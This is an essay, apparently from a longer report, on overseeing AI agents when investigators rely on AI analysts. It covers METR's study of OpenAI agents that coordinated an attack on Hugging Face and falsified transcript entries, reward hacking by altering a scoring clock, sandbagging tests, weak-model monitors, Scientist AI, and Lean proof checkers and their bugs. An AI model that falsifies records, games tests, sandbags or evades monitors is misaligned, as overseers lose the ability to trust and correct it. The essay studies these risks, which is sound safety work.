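A wholesale cover-up is unlikely, because the analysis agents helped to show that hundreds of agents had joined an attack. These results can't rule out selective omission, however. One partial test would be to compare how the model describes its own copies with how it describes other agents. Of the 1,196 transcripts in the larger set, 122 came from GPT-5.6 Sol agents and 1,074 from the internal model. People could judge a sample of passages from each group, without knowing which group each passage came from, to see whether the analyst was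 more lenient towards one. A difference would show favouritism, but not whether it was deliberate. If the analyst was equally lenient towards both groups, people would notice only if their own standard was sound.

### Could people have done it without AI?

METR says a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. The length of the transcripts supports this. If Semafor's estimate of 10,000 novels is about right, the average transcript was as long as seven or eight novels. Three people couldn't have read even a random sample of 30 transcripts in six days, because it would have been as long as about 230 novels.

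The reply justifies using the analysis agents, but it doesn't make their work more reliable. METR is less confident in its understanding of this attack than of simpler incidents that people can investigate by hand. It found that better instructions helped somewhat, but it believes a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors.

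The team therefore had to trust the agents partly because of the schedule. With several months and a larger staff, people could have read the full context of every episode that supported an important conclusion, even if they still left most of the transcripts to AI. But the results would have come later, and METR considers it very valuable to bring in outsiders early. In this case, OpenAI's own understanding was still changing while the team worked.

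### What the findings rest on

These doubts weaken the METR findings that depend on an AI agent's reading of a long document more than those that depend on a search or count that a person can repeat.

| What METR wanted to know | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents used the message board | A text search of OpenAI's records | It misses agents that used only other channels |
| When the agents did things | Estimated times, checked against 20 exact ones | Times may be slightly wrong |
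| How much of the activity the transcripts cover | An attempt to trace 100 random messages to their authors | The sample is small |
| What an agent wrote at a given moment | Passages that people read | AI agents found most of the passages |
| How common a kind of behaviour was | AI classification of transcripts or messages | The result depends on the model and its instructions |
| What an agent was doing over a long run | AI summaries | People often couldn't read enough to verify them |

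The text search is the simplest of these. Anyone with access to the records can read the search term, run the search again and get the same transcripts. But the search didn't cover everywhere the agents communicated, such as files on an outside service. OpenAI estimates that at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages on its own package system were in the place the search covered. METR's understanding is consistent with that estimate, though the team didn't examine it carefully.

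The transcripts recorded roughly when each agent started and stopped, but not when it took each step. The team estimated the times of the steps and compared 20 of the estimates with exact times that OpenAI retrieved. This check was fully external because a computer's clock doesn't depend on any model's output. Checking 20 steps can rule out a method that usually fails, but it could miss occasional failures. If the method went badly wrong for one step in ten, 20 randomly chosen steps would contain no failure about 12% of the time.

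To find out how complete the transcripts were, the team drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript step that had produced each one. METR concluded that the agents in the collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. It also concluded that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, a lower figure because many transcripts have gaps or end too early. For a sample of 100 messages, a share of about 90% has a margin of error of roughly six percentage points. A person could confirm each match by comparing two pieces of text, whether a person or an AI had found it.

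The counts that depend on AI classification are much less firm. METR estimates that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier estimates were about 50%, using looser criteria that also covered some other kinds of tampering. A person doing the count would also have had to decide what to include, but could have explained where they drew the line. METR could only say that the classifier seemed to have interpreted the question narrowly.

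Another search by GPT-5.6 Sol found 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents had falsified some entries. It missed several cases the team knew about, including one by the agent that had started the message board, so 96 is a minimum. These falsifications also affect everything else in the table, because a false record can mislead a text search or a careful human reader as well as an AI analyst. All the falsified entries the team found were small tests and easy to recognise, but METR can't rule out subtler ones.

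Records kept by another organisation are valuable for checking the transcripts. Hugging Face reported that it had cut off the attackers' access on 13 July, and the transcripts show the agents losing access at that time. The agents had no obvious way to falsify both organisations' records.

Passages that people read fall somewhere between the counts and the summaries. The team's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 pieces of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 of them to appear word for word in the public version. A quotation shows that an agent wrote something, but not how typical it was. An analyst that looks for striking passages in 1,300 transcripts can find genuine quotations to support many different stories.

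The long accounts of individual agents have the weakest support. METR says the report includes anecdotes that analysis agents compiled and summarised, which the team couldn't read deeply enough to verify. Readers can be fairly sure that many agents communicated and that a large group attacked Hugging Face. They can be less sure why a particular agent did so unless the report quotes its reasoning, and even then the written reasoning may not be the whole explanation.

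### What METR had already learned about AI analysts

The team had a warning from METR's own *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. The report examined the risk that AI agents used inside AI companies would start operating outside the companies' control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot study, which covered 16 February to 16 March.

In August, METR cited this earlier work as evidence that agents had much worse judgement and reliability than human experts, and often broke constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol was newer than the pilot's models, but the team had the same complaint about its judgement. METR therefore knew the risks when it used AI analysts again.

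### An eleven-week assessment of Anthropic

METR's next large investigation, reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI is speeding up AI development. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. That comes to about 27 person-weeks, compared with less than four at OpenAI.

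METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The clearest public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Anthropic's scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

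According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggests two possible reasons for the 1.4 figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, but considers this very uncertain.

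Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR used them mostly for data analysis. So METR again relied on a company's models while examining that company. But a growth rate calculated from test scores is much easier to verify than a summary of a long transcript. A person can read the code and rerun it on the same scores, and so could find a mistake or slant in the calculation without having to judge the model's character.

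In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), people answered with little effort and faster work by individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. Overseers who feel that an assistant has made them much more effective should be cautious for similar reasons.

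The investigators depended on people at Anthropic too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's description of two staff members it worked with especially closely, who collected data, did analysis and gave feedback. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) thezvi also says METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they simply found what they were looking for.

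METR changed its view of possible research bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, so it isn't confident in its conclusion that no major bottleneck is in sight. The investigators at OpenAI also revised their report heavily after each new set of data. In both cases, access to more information let them correct mistakes they might not have found by reading the original material more carefully.

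### Evidence that readers can't see

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and indicate where they depended on the removed evidence.

Because of the redactions, readers also have to take METR's word that it checked the models' work thoroughly. Infobae reports that METR thinks readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He still thought they were right, because the details are commercially sensitive and could give others a plan for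 faster progress.

thezvi takes METR to be implying that its full case is stronger than the public one. That may be so, but readers can't confirm it. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, there was some disagreement within METR's own team. Someone with access to the same data might reach a different conclusion.

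A related case shows why outside review of a developer's self-assessment matters. In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its own models, including the risk from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thinks it is plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both organisations had seen extensive internal data but disagreed about whether a warning was due.

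Anthropic has since given six METR employees equipment, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported in October. This access should let them follow up suspicious results and ask for records that a visitor wouldn't know about. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Six people still can't read everything that thousands of agents write, so they will need to decide which material to give to AI analysts and how to test the analysts' findings.

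### When developers' models assess themselves

Companies also use their models to measure the models' own progress. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimated share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings behind these estimates.

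A model that gave Claude too much credit would inflate the index, but the February figure limits how large one form of this bias could be. Suppose the model wrongly credited Claude with leading a fixed share of the tasks that people led. It credited Claude with less than 1% of the total in February, so that share can't have been much more than 1%. The same share would explain at most about one percentage point of the 26% in August.

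A bias that affects only borderline cases could have a much larger effect. In February, there may have been few tasks in which Claude did enough to make it debatable who was leading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that by August 20% of tasks were borderline and the rating model counted all of them as led by Claude. If people would have counted none of them that way, a true share of 6% would appear as 26%. Replacing the rating model between the two months could also change the result. To check, people could rate a random sample from both months, plus extra borderline cases, and compare their ratings with the model's.

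The accuracy of the ratings matters beyond Anthropic because others are already using them to make forecasts. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027. That date will be too early if the rating model increasingly overstates Claude's part, or too late if the model increasingly understates it.

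Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the testing and safety report released with the model in February 2026, discloses that staff under time pressure used the model extensively to debug its own evaluation programs and analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model could influence the tools meant to measure it.

Even without trying to deceive anyone, the model might mistake a correct failing result for a bug and "repair" the test so that the model passed. Changes to a program are at least easier to inspect than a judgement about someone's motives. People can read the changes line by line, or run the old and new versions of the test on the same answers and examine every answer whose score changed.

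## Do weaker or simpler tools escape the circle?

OpenAI's investigators could have used an older, weaker model instead of GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. The weaker model would probably have misread more of them, but the investigators would have had less reason to fear that it was covering for the attackers. Whether the weaker model is the better choice depends on how weak a model has to be before people can trust it, and how useful a model that weak still is.

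### A model too weak to scheme

*Trustworthy and untrustworthy models*, a post on LessWrong, calls a model trustworthy if it doesn't deliberately keep quiet about a danger, even if it makes many other mistakes. People can't assume this of a copy of the system they are overseeing, because if they suspect that the system might try to escape, they can hardly rely on it to report its own attempts.

This kind of trust makes an overseer's tests more informative, because a model that isn't hiding anything should make about as many mistakes on new transcripts as on similar ones whose contents people already know.

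The evidence for trusting a model is usually about its abilities, because nobody has a good way to examine its intentions. A weak model counts as trusted because it couldn't plan and carry out a deception even if it had a reason to. A capable model may count as untrusted even if it is well-meaning.

### How overseers could test for weakness

A model might only be pretending to be weak. *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models*, a forum post from 2023, proposes a test that takes this into account:

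1. The testers write multiple-choice questions about how a misaligned model should plan a betrayal, and about the model's own situation, such as how much of its code people read before running it.
2. They train a copy of the model on some of the questions, with the correct answers.
3. They test the copy on the remaining questions, without letting it write out its reasoning.
4. If it still does badly, they conclude that it lacks the knowledge and planning ability to deceive them.

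The training is meant to prevent sandbagging. A model that hid its knowledge would have to keep choosing wrong answers while the training pushed it towards right ones. The proposal relies on the hypothesis that models can't do this when people can check the answers. The auditing games described earlier give the hypothesis some support, since training on a single correct solution could recover hidden abilities. This training sometimes improved honest models too, which matters less here. An overseer who sees a weak model improve may reject a harmless assistant and lose some help, but won't end up trusting a deceptive one as a result.

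A more serious problem is that the test measures only what a model can work out in a single forward pass, the calculation that produces one token. In 2023 it seemed reasonable to assume that a model would have to write down any longer plan where people could see it. One commenter objected that reinforcement learning might teach a model to spread its planning over many passes in a form people can't read. The post's author agreed that the argument holds only if models don't keep hidden notes like these. Agents now write so much reasoning that people don't read most of it, even when it is in plain English. So the test would have to let models reason at length, and fewer would then count as weak.

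Another commenter pointed out that a model may not need to work out how to deceive, because its training text is full of people deceiving each other. A model that scores low on questions about strategy could still imitate them, but it is less likely to keep up a long deception, since keeping a story consistent across many transcripts takes planning.

### The ability an assistant needs and the ability it must lack

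A trusted weaker model can help only if it is capable enough to be useful but not capable enough to deceive its overseers without their noticing. This is possible only if being useful takes less ability than deceiving them unnoticed. *Control protocols don't always need to know which models are scheming* says that a monitor that is too strong might lie, and one that is too weak might not notice the danger.

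Better precautions can raise *d* somewhat, but *u* rises with the overseen system, because a more capable system's work is longer and harder to follow. Suppose, as a simple model, that the assistant needs a fixed fraction *r* of the overseen system's ability *s*, so that *u* = *rs*. Overseers can then use a trusted model only while

*s* < *d* ÷ *r*

If *d* is 100 on some scale and *r* is 0.8, trusted models remain useful until the overseen system reaches 125. If reorganising the work lowers *r* to 0.5, they remain useful until the system reaches 200. Nobody has such a scale, and the relationship may not be proportional. But as long as *u* rises with *s*, reorganising the work only delays the point when trusted models stop being useful.

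Overseers don't know *d* exactly either. If their tests place it between 80 and 120, they have to act as though it were 80. With *r* at 0.8, they would then run out of usable assistants when the overseen system reached 100.

The ability to detect scheming also overlaps with the ability to scheme. An assistant that looks for scheming has to understand how a schemer would hide its plans, which is much of what the test for weakness measures. Recognising a plan is probably easier than carrying one out, so there may be some gap between *u* and *d*. But a model that fails every question about betrayal is unlikely to be good at spotting betrayal.

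GPT-4 may already have been on the wrong side of *u* for some jobs. According to the 2023 post, it would probably do poorly on the test for weakness, which would make it a trusted model. But in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, GPT-4's advice on how to check its answers didn't help people find its mistakes.

### When small steps help

Overseers can lower *u* by dividing the work. They can ask a model whether each command deletes a file, changes a test or contacts an outside server, instead of asking whether the agent behaved well over a transcript as long as seven novels. This works when the fault is visible in one place. For example, the agent in METR's collection that replaced the scoring program's clock did so in its code and explained the trick in a comment. A weak model could have flagged that passage without understanding the rest of the task.

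Dividing the work helps much less when each step looks harmless and only the sequence is suspicious. For example, an agent may have a good reason to read a password and, an hour later, to connect to another computer. Context can also change the meaning of a step, as METR's team found when it mistook one agent's name for a phase of a project. Someone has to decide how much context to supply with each part and how to combine the answers. If a strong model makes these decisions, it determines what the weak models see, so the overseer again depends on a strong model.

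False alarms also add up over a long transcript. If a weak model wrongly flags one harmless part in 1,000, independently of the others, and each transcript has 200 parts, about 18% of harmless transcripts will contain a false flag. To keep this to 5%, the model could wrongly flag no more than about one part in 3,900.

### When checking is easier than producing

A weak checker can assess a much stronger system if checking an answer is far easier than finding it. Most people would have to try many possibilities to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051. But they can check 83 and 97 with one multiplication, which works even if the person who suggested those numbers is dishonest.

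Often only one of the possible answers to a question is easy to check. One input that makes a program crash proves that the program has a fault, but no single input proves that it has none. Likewise, one passage in an agent's transcript can show that it cheated, but no single passage can show that it was honest throughout. Overseers who want to know that a system is safe usually need the answer that is hard to check.

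Written mathematics can be hard to check too. OpenAI had a model attempt ten research problems in February 2026, and *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) says it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. Weaker models may not be able to replace the experts. In October, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*, mathematician Melissa Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about a striking result from a newer, unreleased model. GPT-5.6 Sol called the result a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. That is sensible advice about an unreviewed proof, but a model that can't follow a new argument might give the same answer whether the argument is right or wrong.

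### Older models and other developers' models

An older model has advantages besides being weaker. People have used it long enough to know many of its faults. It was also trained before the overseen system existed, so that system can't have influenced its training. The overseen system could still interfere with the copy in use unless the developer keeps that copy secure.

How much accuracy an overseer loses by using older models depends on the task. Tests on METR's transcripts suggest that an overseer using models a year behind the newest might miss about one in eight cases of reward hacking. That could be acceptable if using older models ruled out deception, but nobody has shown that the auditors of 2025 are below *d*. And if the newer model inherited blind spots from the older one, the older model will miss the same faults.

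A model from another developer avoids the problem of a model judging its own copies, and it may have had different training. This reduces shared bias by an uncertain amount, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The outside model is not necessarily less capable of deception, and two scheming models might cooperate if it suited both, even if different companies made them. A company may also not want to show a competitor the transcripts of its unreleased systems.

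### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to keep an assistant's ability but remove its reasons to deceive. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed "Scientist AI", a system that forms theories about the world and uses them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. If it worked as intended, overseers would not need to keep the assistant's ability below *d*, because even a very capable one would have no reason to deceive them.

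Bengio's organisation, LawZero, thinks part of the problem comes from training assistants to please. Its paper *The Case for Scientist AI* says this teaches a model to care about the consequences of what it writes, and that the model may acquire goals nobody intended. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues say that agency requires intelligence, goals and the means to act. They want to build a very intelligent system with limited goals and limited means to act.

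Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design in more detail:

1. The developers separate facts from claims in the training data. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The data record that the company said so, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether it is true.
2. They train the predictor to give each statement the probability that the evidence supports. The training uses a fixed set of data, and nobody may reward or select a version because of what happened when people used its predictions.
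3. For harder questions, a second component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, much like the steps of an argument. The predictor estimates the probability of each.
4. Before the system releases an answer, the predictor estimates the harm that might result. If releasing the answer would raise the odds of harm by more than a set factor compared with staying silent, the system withholds it.

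Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest because it has no strategy behind its answers. It may still be wrong. Their safety argument concerns harms that a predictor could bring about only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way over many questions. They expect predictors that do this to be extremely rare among all possible ones, and nothing in the training should favour them. They express this as a limit:

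probability of getting a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones, measured at the level of fit to the data where that share is largest. *C* is the factor by which training could increase the share. In an invented example, *R* is one in a billion and training makes dangerous predictors at most 1,000 times as common, so the probability of getting one is at most one in a million. If *C* could be a billion, the limit would guarantee nothing. Bengio and colleagues argue that *C* and *R* are both small, but the theorem doesn't establish this. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that it is hard to prove anything mathematically about the safety of neural networks, so proposals like this need extra assumptions.

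A commenter on the 2025 proposal, *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, doubted that a system could form hypotheses about the whole world without forming any about itself or developing something equivalent to lasting goals. They objected in particular to the description of Scientist AI as having no situational awareness. The 2026 version relies less on the system being unaware of itself. The predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers, but the proposal argues that its training gives it no reason to prefer one effect to another. This will not reassure critics who think that goals could emerge without being rewarded.

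Another critique, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, says that a predictor asked how to cure cancer could describe a plan that begins with building an AI agent. The guardrail in step 4 should stop dangerous answers like this, but it relies on the predictor's estimate of the danger. If the data contain too little about a hazard, the predictor may suggest something dangerous and also approve it without being dishonest. Bengio and colleagues leave honest mistakes outside their safety argument. They also acknowledge that a predictor could hold beliefs it can't put into words, which the Explainer wouldn't reveal.

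To check that a predictor had been built this way, overseers could read the training program and make sure it contains no reward for consequences, which is easier than judging a finished model's intentions. The sorting of the data would be harder to verify. Bengio and colleagues state what the sorting has to achieve but don't provide a complete method. If a present-day language model did the sorting, its biases could affect what the predictor treats as evidence.

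Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for a podcast in April 2026, reports that some critics also expect Scientist AI to arrive too late, because the most advanced models are improving quickly and are so expensive to match. Scientist AI is still a design that might make deception unlikely, and overseers cannot yet use it as an assistant.

### Tools that read a model's internal workings

Interpretability tools examine the numbers inside a model instead of the text it writes. One of the simplest is a probe. To build one, researchers record these numbers while the model processes statements that people have labelled true or false. They then fit a formula, a weighted sum of the numbers, that tends to give high totals for false statements and low totals for true ones. If the formula also works on new statements, overseers can apply it while the model answers their questions.

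A formula like this is too simple to scheme, and a convincing answer isn't enough to fool it. But it may be detecting a difference between the two sets of statements other than truth, such as more negative wording in the false ones. To make it detect lying, researchers also need examples of the model lying. They can instruct the model to lie, but its internal values may look different when it lies for reasons of its own.

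More ambitious tools are meant to explain what thousands of a model's parts do. That is too much work to do by hand, so some researchers have language models write the explanations and other models score them, as in the comparison of GPT and Gemini judges described earlier. The internal values are independent evidence, but the overseer again depends on AI to interpret them.

### Text search and tamper-evident logs

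Ordinary software can avoid this dependence when the question needs no interpretation. A text search for a password finds every transcript that contains it, but doesn't show whether the agent stole the password or had permission to use it.

Overseers also need to know that the records are genuine, which a tamper-evident log helps them check. The log uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that is almost certainly different for each text. For each new entry, the logging program calculates a code from that entry and the previous entry's code. If someone changes entry 500, its code and all the later ones no longer match. That person could recalculate them all, so the overseer regularly sends the latest code to another organisation. A rewritten log won't match the codes kept there.

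Such a log reveals changes to old entries, but it can't show that an entry was true when the program recorded it. Some of the agents at OpenAI falsified entries in their transcripts. If an agent falsifies an entry before it reaches the log, the log will preserve the false version. The program that records an agent's commands therefore has to run somewhere the agent can't reach.

### Why a proof checker doesn't have to trust the prover

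Mathematical proofs can be divided into steps so small that a simple program can check each one. Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs in a form that a computer can check. The checking is done by a small part of Lean called the kernel. It works roughly like this:

1. Someone writes a statement in Lean, such as "the sum of two even numbers is even", with a definition of "even".
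2. A person or an AI looks for a proof by any method they like.
3. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps. Here, the two numbers are 2*m* and 2*n*, and their sum is 2(*m* + *n*), which fits the definition.
4. The kernel checks that each step follows from definitions, accepted axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. If one doesn't, it rejects the proof.

The kernel applies the same rules to every proof, regardless of how or why the prover found it, or how capable or honest the prover is. Longer proofs take more computing time, but the same kernel can check them. In the terms used above, *u* hardly rises with the ability of the system that wrote the proof.

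Mistakes and tricks are still possible outside the kernel. The Lean manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain accidental errors, from malicious ones, and it puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious category. It describes four levels of checking:

1. Blue ticks appear beside a theorem in the editor when the kernel has accepted its proof.
2. A command lists the axioms behind the proof. This exposes gaps, because Lean lets people leave part of a proof unfinished and treats that part as an axiom.
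3. A separate program sends the stored proofs through the kernel again.
4. A person writes the statement in a separate, trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the proof in an isolated environment and checks that it proves the trusted statement. It can use the kernel and a checker that other people wrote.

Even the fourth level relies on Lean's logic, the comparator and its isolation, and the absence of bugs that affect all the checkers at once. It also depends on the person having written the right statement.

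### When the checker has a bug

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The real proof is very long, but Lean showed blue ticks beside this short, nonsensical one. The fault was in how Lean handles pieces of text, not in its kernel.

A more serious case had occurred in July, when someone published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. The kernel and an independent checker called nanoda both accepted it, according to a security notice from Openwall (2026). The kernel had a bug that could make it accept any statement. Nanoda didn't have that bug, but Lean (2026) warned that a single proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and a different bug in nanoda. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more such cases because AI systems are very good at exploiting bugs in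 kernels.

So a prover's ability matters somewhat, because a stronger one may find bugs that a weaker one would miss. But people can fix a bug in a small program much more easily than a bias in a language model. Lean's developers released a repair three days after the false disproof appeared, and anyone can run the repaired kernel on old proofs. Additional checkers also help, as a second compiler does in diverse double-compiling. Lean has kernels written by different people in several programming languages, and a disagreement between them can expose a bug.

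AI can help find these bugs without creating a new circle. According to Lean, Patrick Hulin found another kernel bug in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. People can confirm a bug like this without trusting the model, by running a false proof and seeing whether the kernel accepts it.

### What the Lean proofs of OpenAI's results guarantee

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They contained 372 groups of related results from a test with about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many came with Lean proofs, but many didn't.

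The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) says a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI revised another 14, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. A working kernel would reject a proof that depended on a sign error, but only if someone had translated the proof into Lean.

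Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs by late November. If each group has one main result, about 216 results still had no Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be right or repairable but worries that some of those without Lean versions contain serious errors.

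The same model can find a result and formalise it without making the check worthless. In August, OpenAI released ten results from an internal version of its Astra model. According to the company's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which then formalised each argument. The Lean kernel checked the proofs, so readers did not have to rely on the model's own verdict, which they would have had little reason to trust. The manuscripts ran to 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), but readers who only want to know whether the results are true can skip the arguments and study the formal statements and the definitions they use.

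Readers can't rely on the kernel to check the written argument, because it checks only the Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², when the correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors without noting the change. Lean accepted the result, even though the proof that the user wanted to check was still wrong.

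Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI had announced in September that a solution to these equations could break down in a finite time. The paper bounds the derivatives of one function up to order *m* using derivatives of another up to order *m* + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs derivatives up to order *m* + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound by a different argument. The researchers say only that the Lean code doesn't show the paper to be right, not that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

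Overseers face the same problem when a model explains how it reached an answer. Checking the answer doesn't show that the explanation is accurate. This matters little to someone who needs only the answer, but an overseer often reads the explanation to find out what the model was trying to do.

A formal statement can also mean something other than what its author intended. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, because they don't include negatives. A careless statement about differences could therefore be true in Lean and false in ordinary mathematics. Someone has to read the statement and every definition it depends on, and if they ask the prover what it means, they are again relying on the system they are trying to check.

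Bastounis and colleagues argue that no computer program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, but people can still settle particular cases. Lean's leaderboard for AI provers shows one way to divide the work: people carefully review each new problem, then the comparator automatically checks the solutions. The human part may become the slower one. OpenAI says its model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, and that formalising and checking the solution took another 17. Mathematicians were still trying to follow the argument weeks later.

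An outside check also requires access to the work being checked. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, rests on a firm mathematical foundation. It kept the 1,147 pages private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with them, so other people couldn't run a checker on the proof.

Few of an overseer's questions are about mathematics, although some can be put in mathematical form. For example, a developer might prove that a program never writes outside a certain folder. Such a proof covers only the statement proved, and it assumes that the computer running the program works properly. *Who watches the watchers* describes automated tests of lean-zip, a file-compression program with correctness proofs in Lean. The tests found a memory error in the Lean software that lean-zip runs on, which a 156-byte file could trigger,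 and another fault in lean-zip's own code for reading archives. Nobody knows how to write "this agent is not scheming" as a statement that Lean could check.

| Tool | Faults it removes | Faults that remain | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted weaker model | Deception, while its ability is below *d* | More honest errors, and bias it shares with related models | Does this short passage contain a familiar kind of misconduct? |
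| Older model | Influence of the overseen system on its training, and deception if it is weak enough | Honest errors, and blind spots that newer models inherited | How common is a kind of misconduct that people already know? |
| Another developer's model | Favouritism towards its own copies, and some shared bias | Mistakes common to most models, and deception if it is capable enough | Does a model with different training disagree? |
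| Scientist AI, if it works as designed | Deception | Honest errors, and gaps or biases in the data | How likely is this claim to be true, or this action to do harm? |
| Probe of internal values | Reliance on what the model says | Misleading labels, and lies unlike the examples | Do the model's internal values resemble those in known lies? |
| Text search | Bias and deception in the reading | Different wording, and false records | Which transcripts contain these words? |
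| Tamper-evident log | Unnoticed changes to old entries | Entries that were false from the start | Has anyone changed this record? |
| Proof checker | Errors, bias and deception in the formal proof, apart from bugs in the checker | A formal statement that doesn't mean what people intended | Does this statement follow from these axioms? |

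## Can trust be passed from one generation of AI to the next?

Overseers can't use a proof checker to find out whether an agent is scheming, and a model too weak to scheme may also be too weak to catch a stronger system that does. Supporters of gradual handover accept that overseers will need capable assistants, and hope to build trust in them one generation at a time.

### The plan, step by step

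Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, set out a typical version of this plan before criticising it:

1. People build agents that can do practical safety research, such as writing code, running experiments and designing tests. They confirm that these agents aren't scheming.
2. People and agents together study the next generation, which is somewhat more capable. They combine their results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that the new agents aren't scheming.
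3. If the estimated risk is low enough, the developer puts the new agents to work, partly on assessing the generation after them.
4. The process repeats, and people delegate a larger share of the research each time.
5. Once agents outperform people at every relevant task, people give them the main responsibility for the research.

If the gap between generations stays small, the old agents should be able to do the research needed to check the new ones. Trust in each generation would then trace back to agents that people checked without AI help.

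People have to be able to make that first check themselves, though. METR's investigators already needed GPT-5.6 Sol to read what OpenAI's agents had written, so the chain might have to start from older agents, or from agents that do much shorter tasks.

### From OpenAI's plan to Leike's later view

In 2023, Leike and Sutskever announced a "Superalignment" team at OpenAI. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast episode about the plan, the team would try to build a trustworthy, roughly human-level AI that could do alignment research, then use it to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The team gave itself four years but has since disbanded.

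Leike now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and still favours this approach. Transformer reports that he doesn't think people are ready to align systems smarter than themselves. He hopes they can manage the "much easier" task of building a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well.

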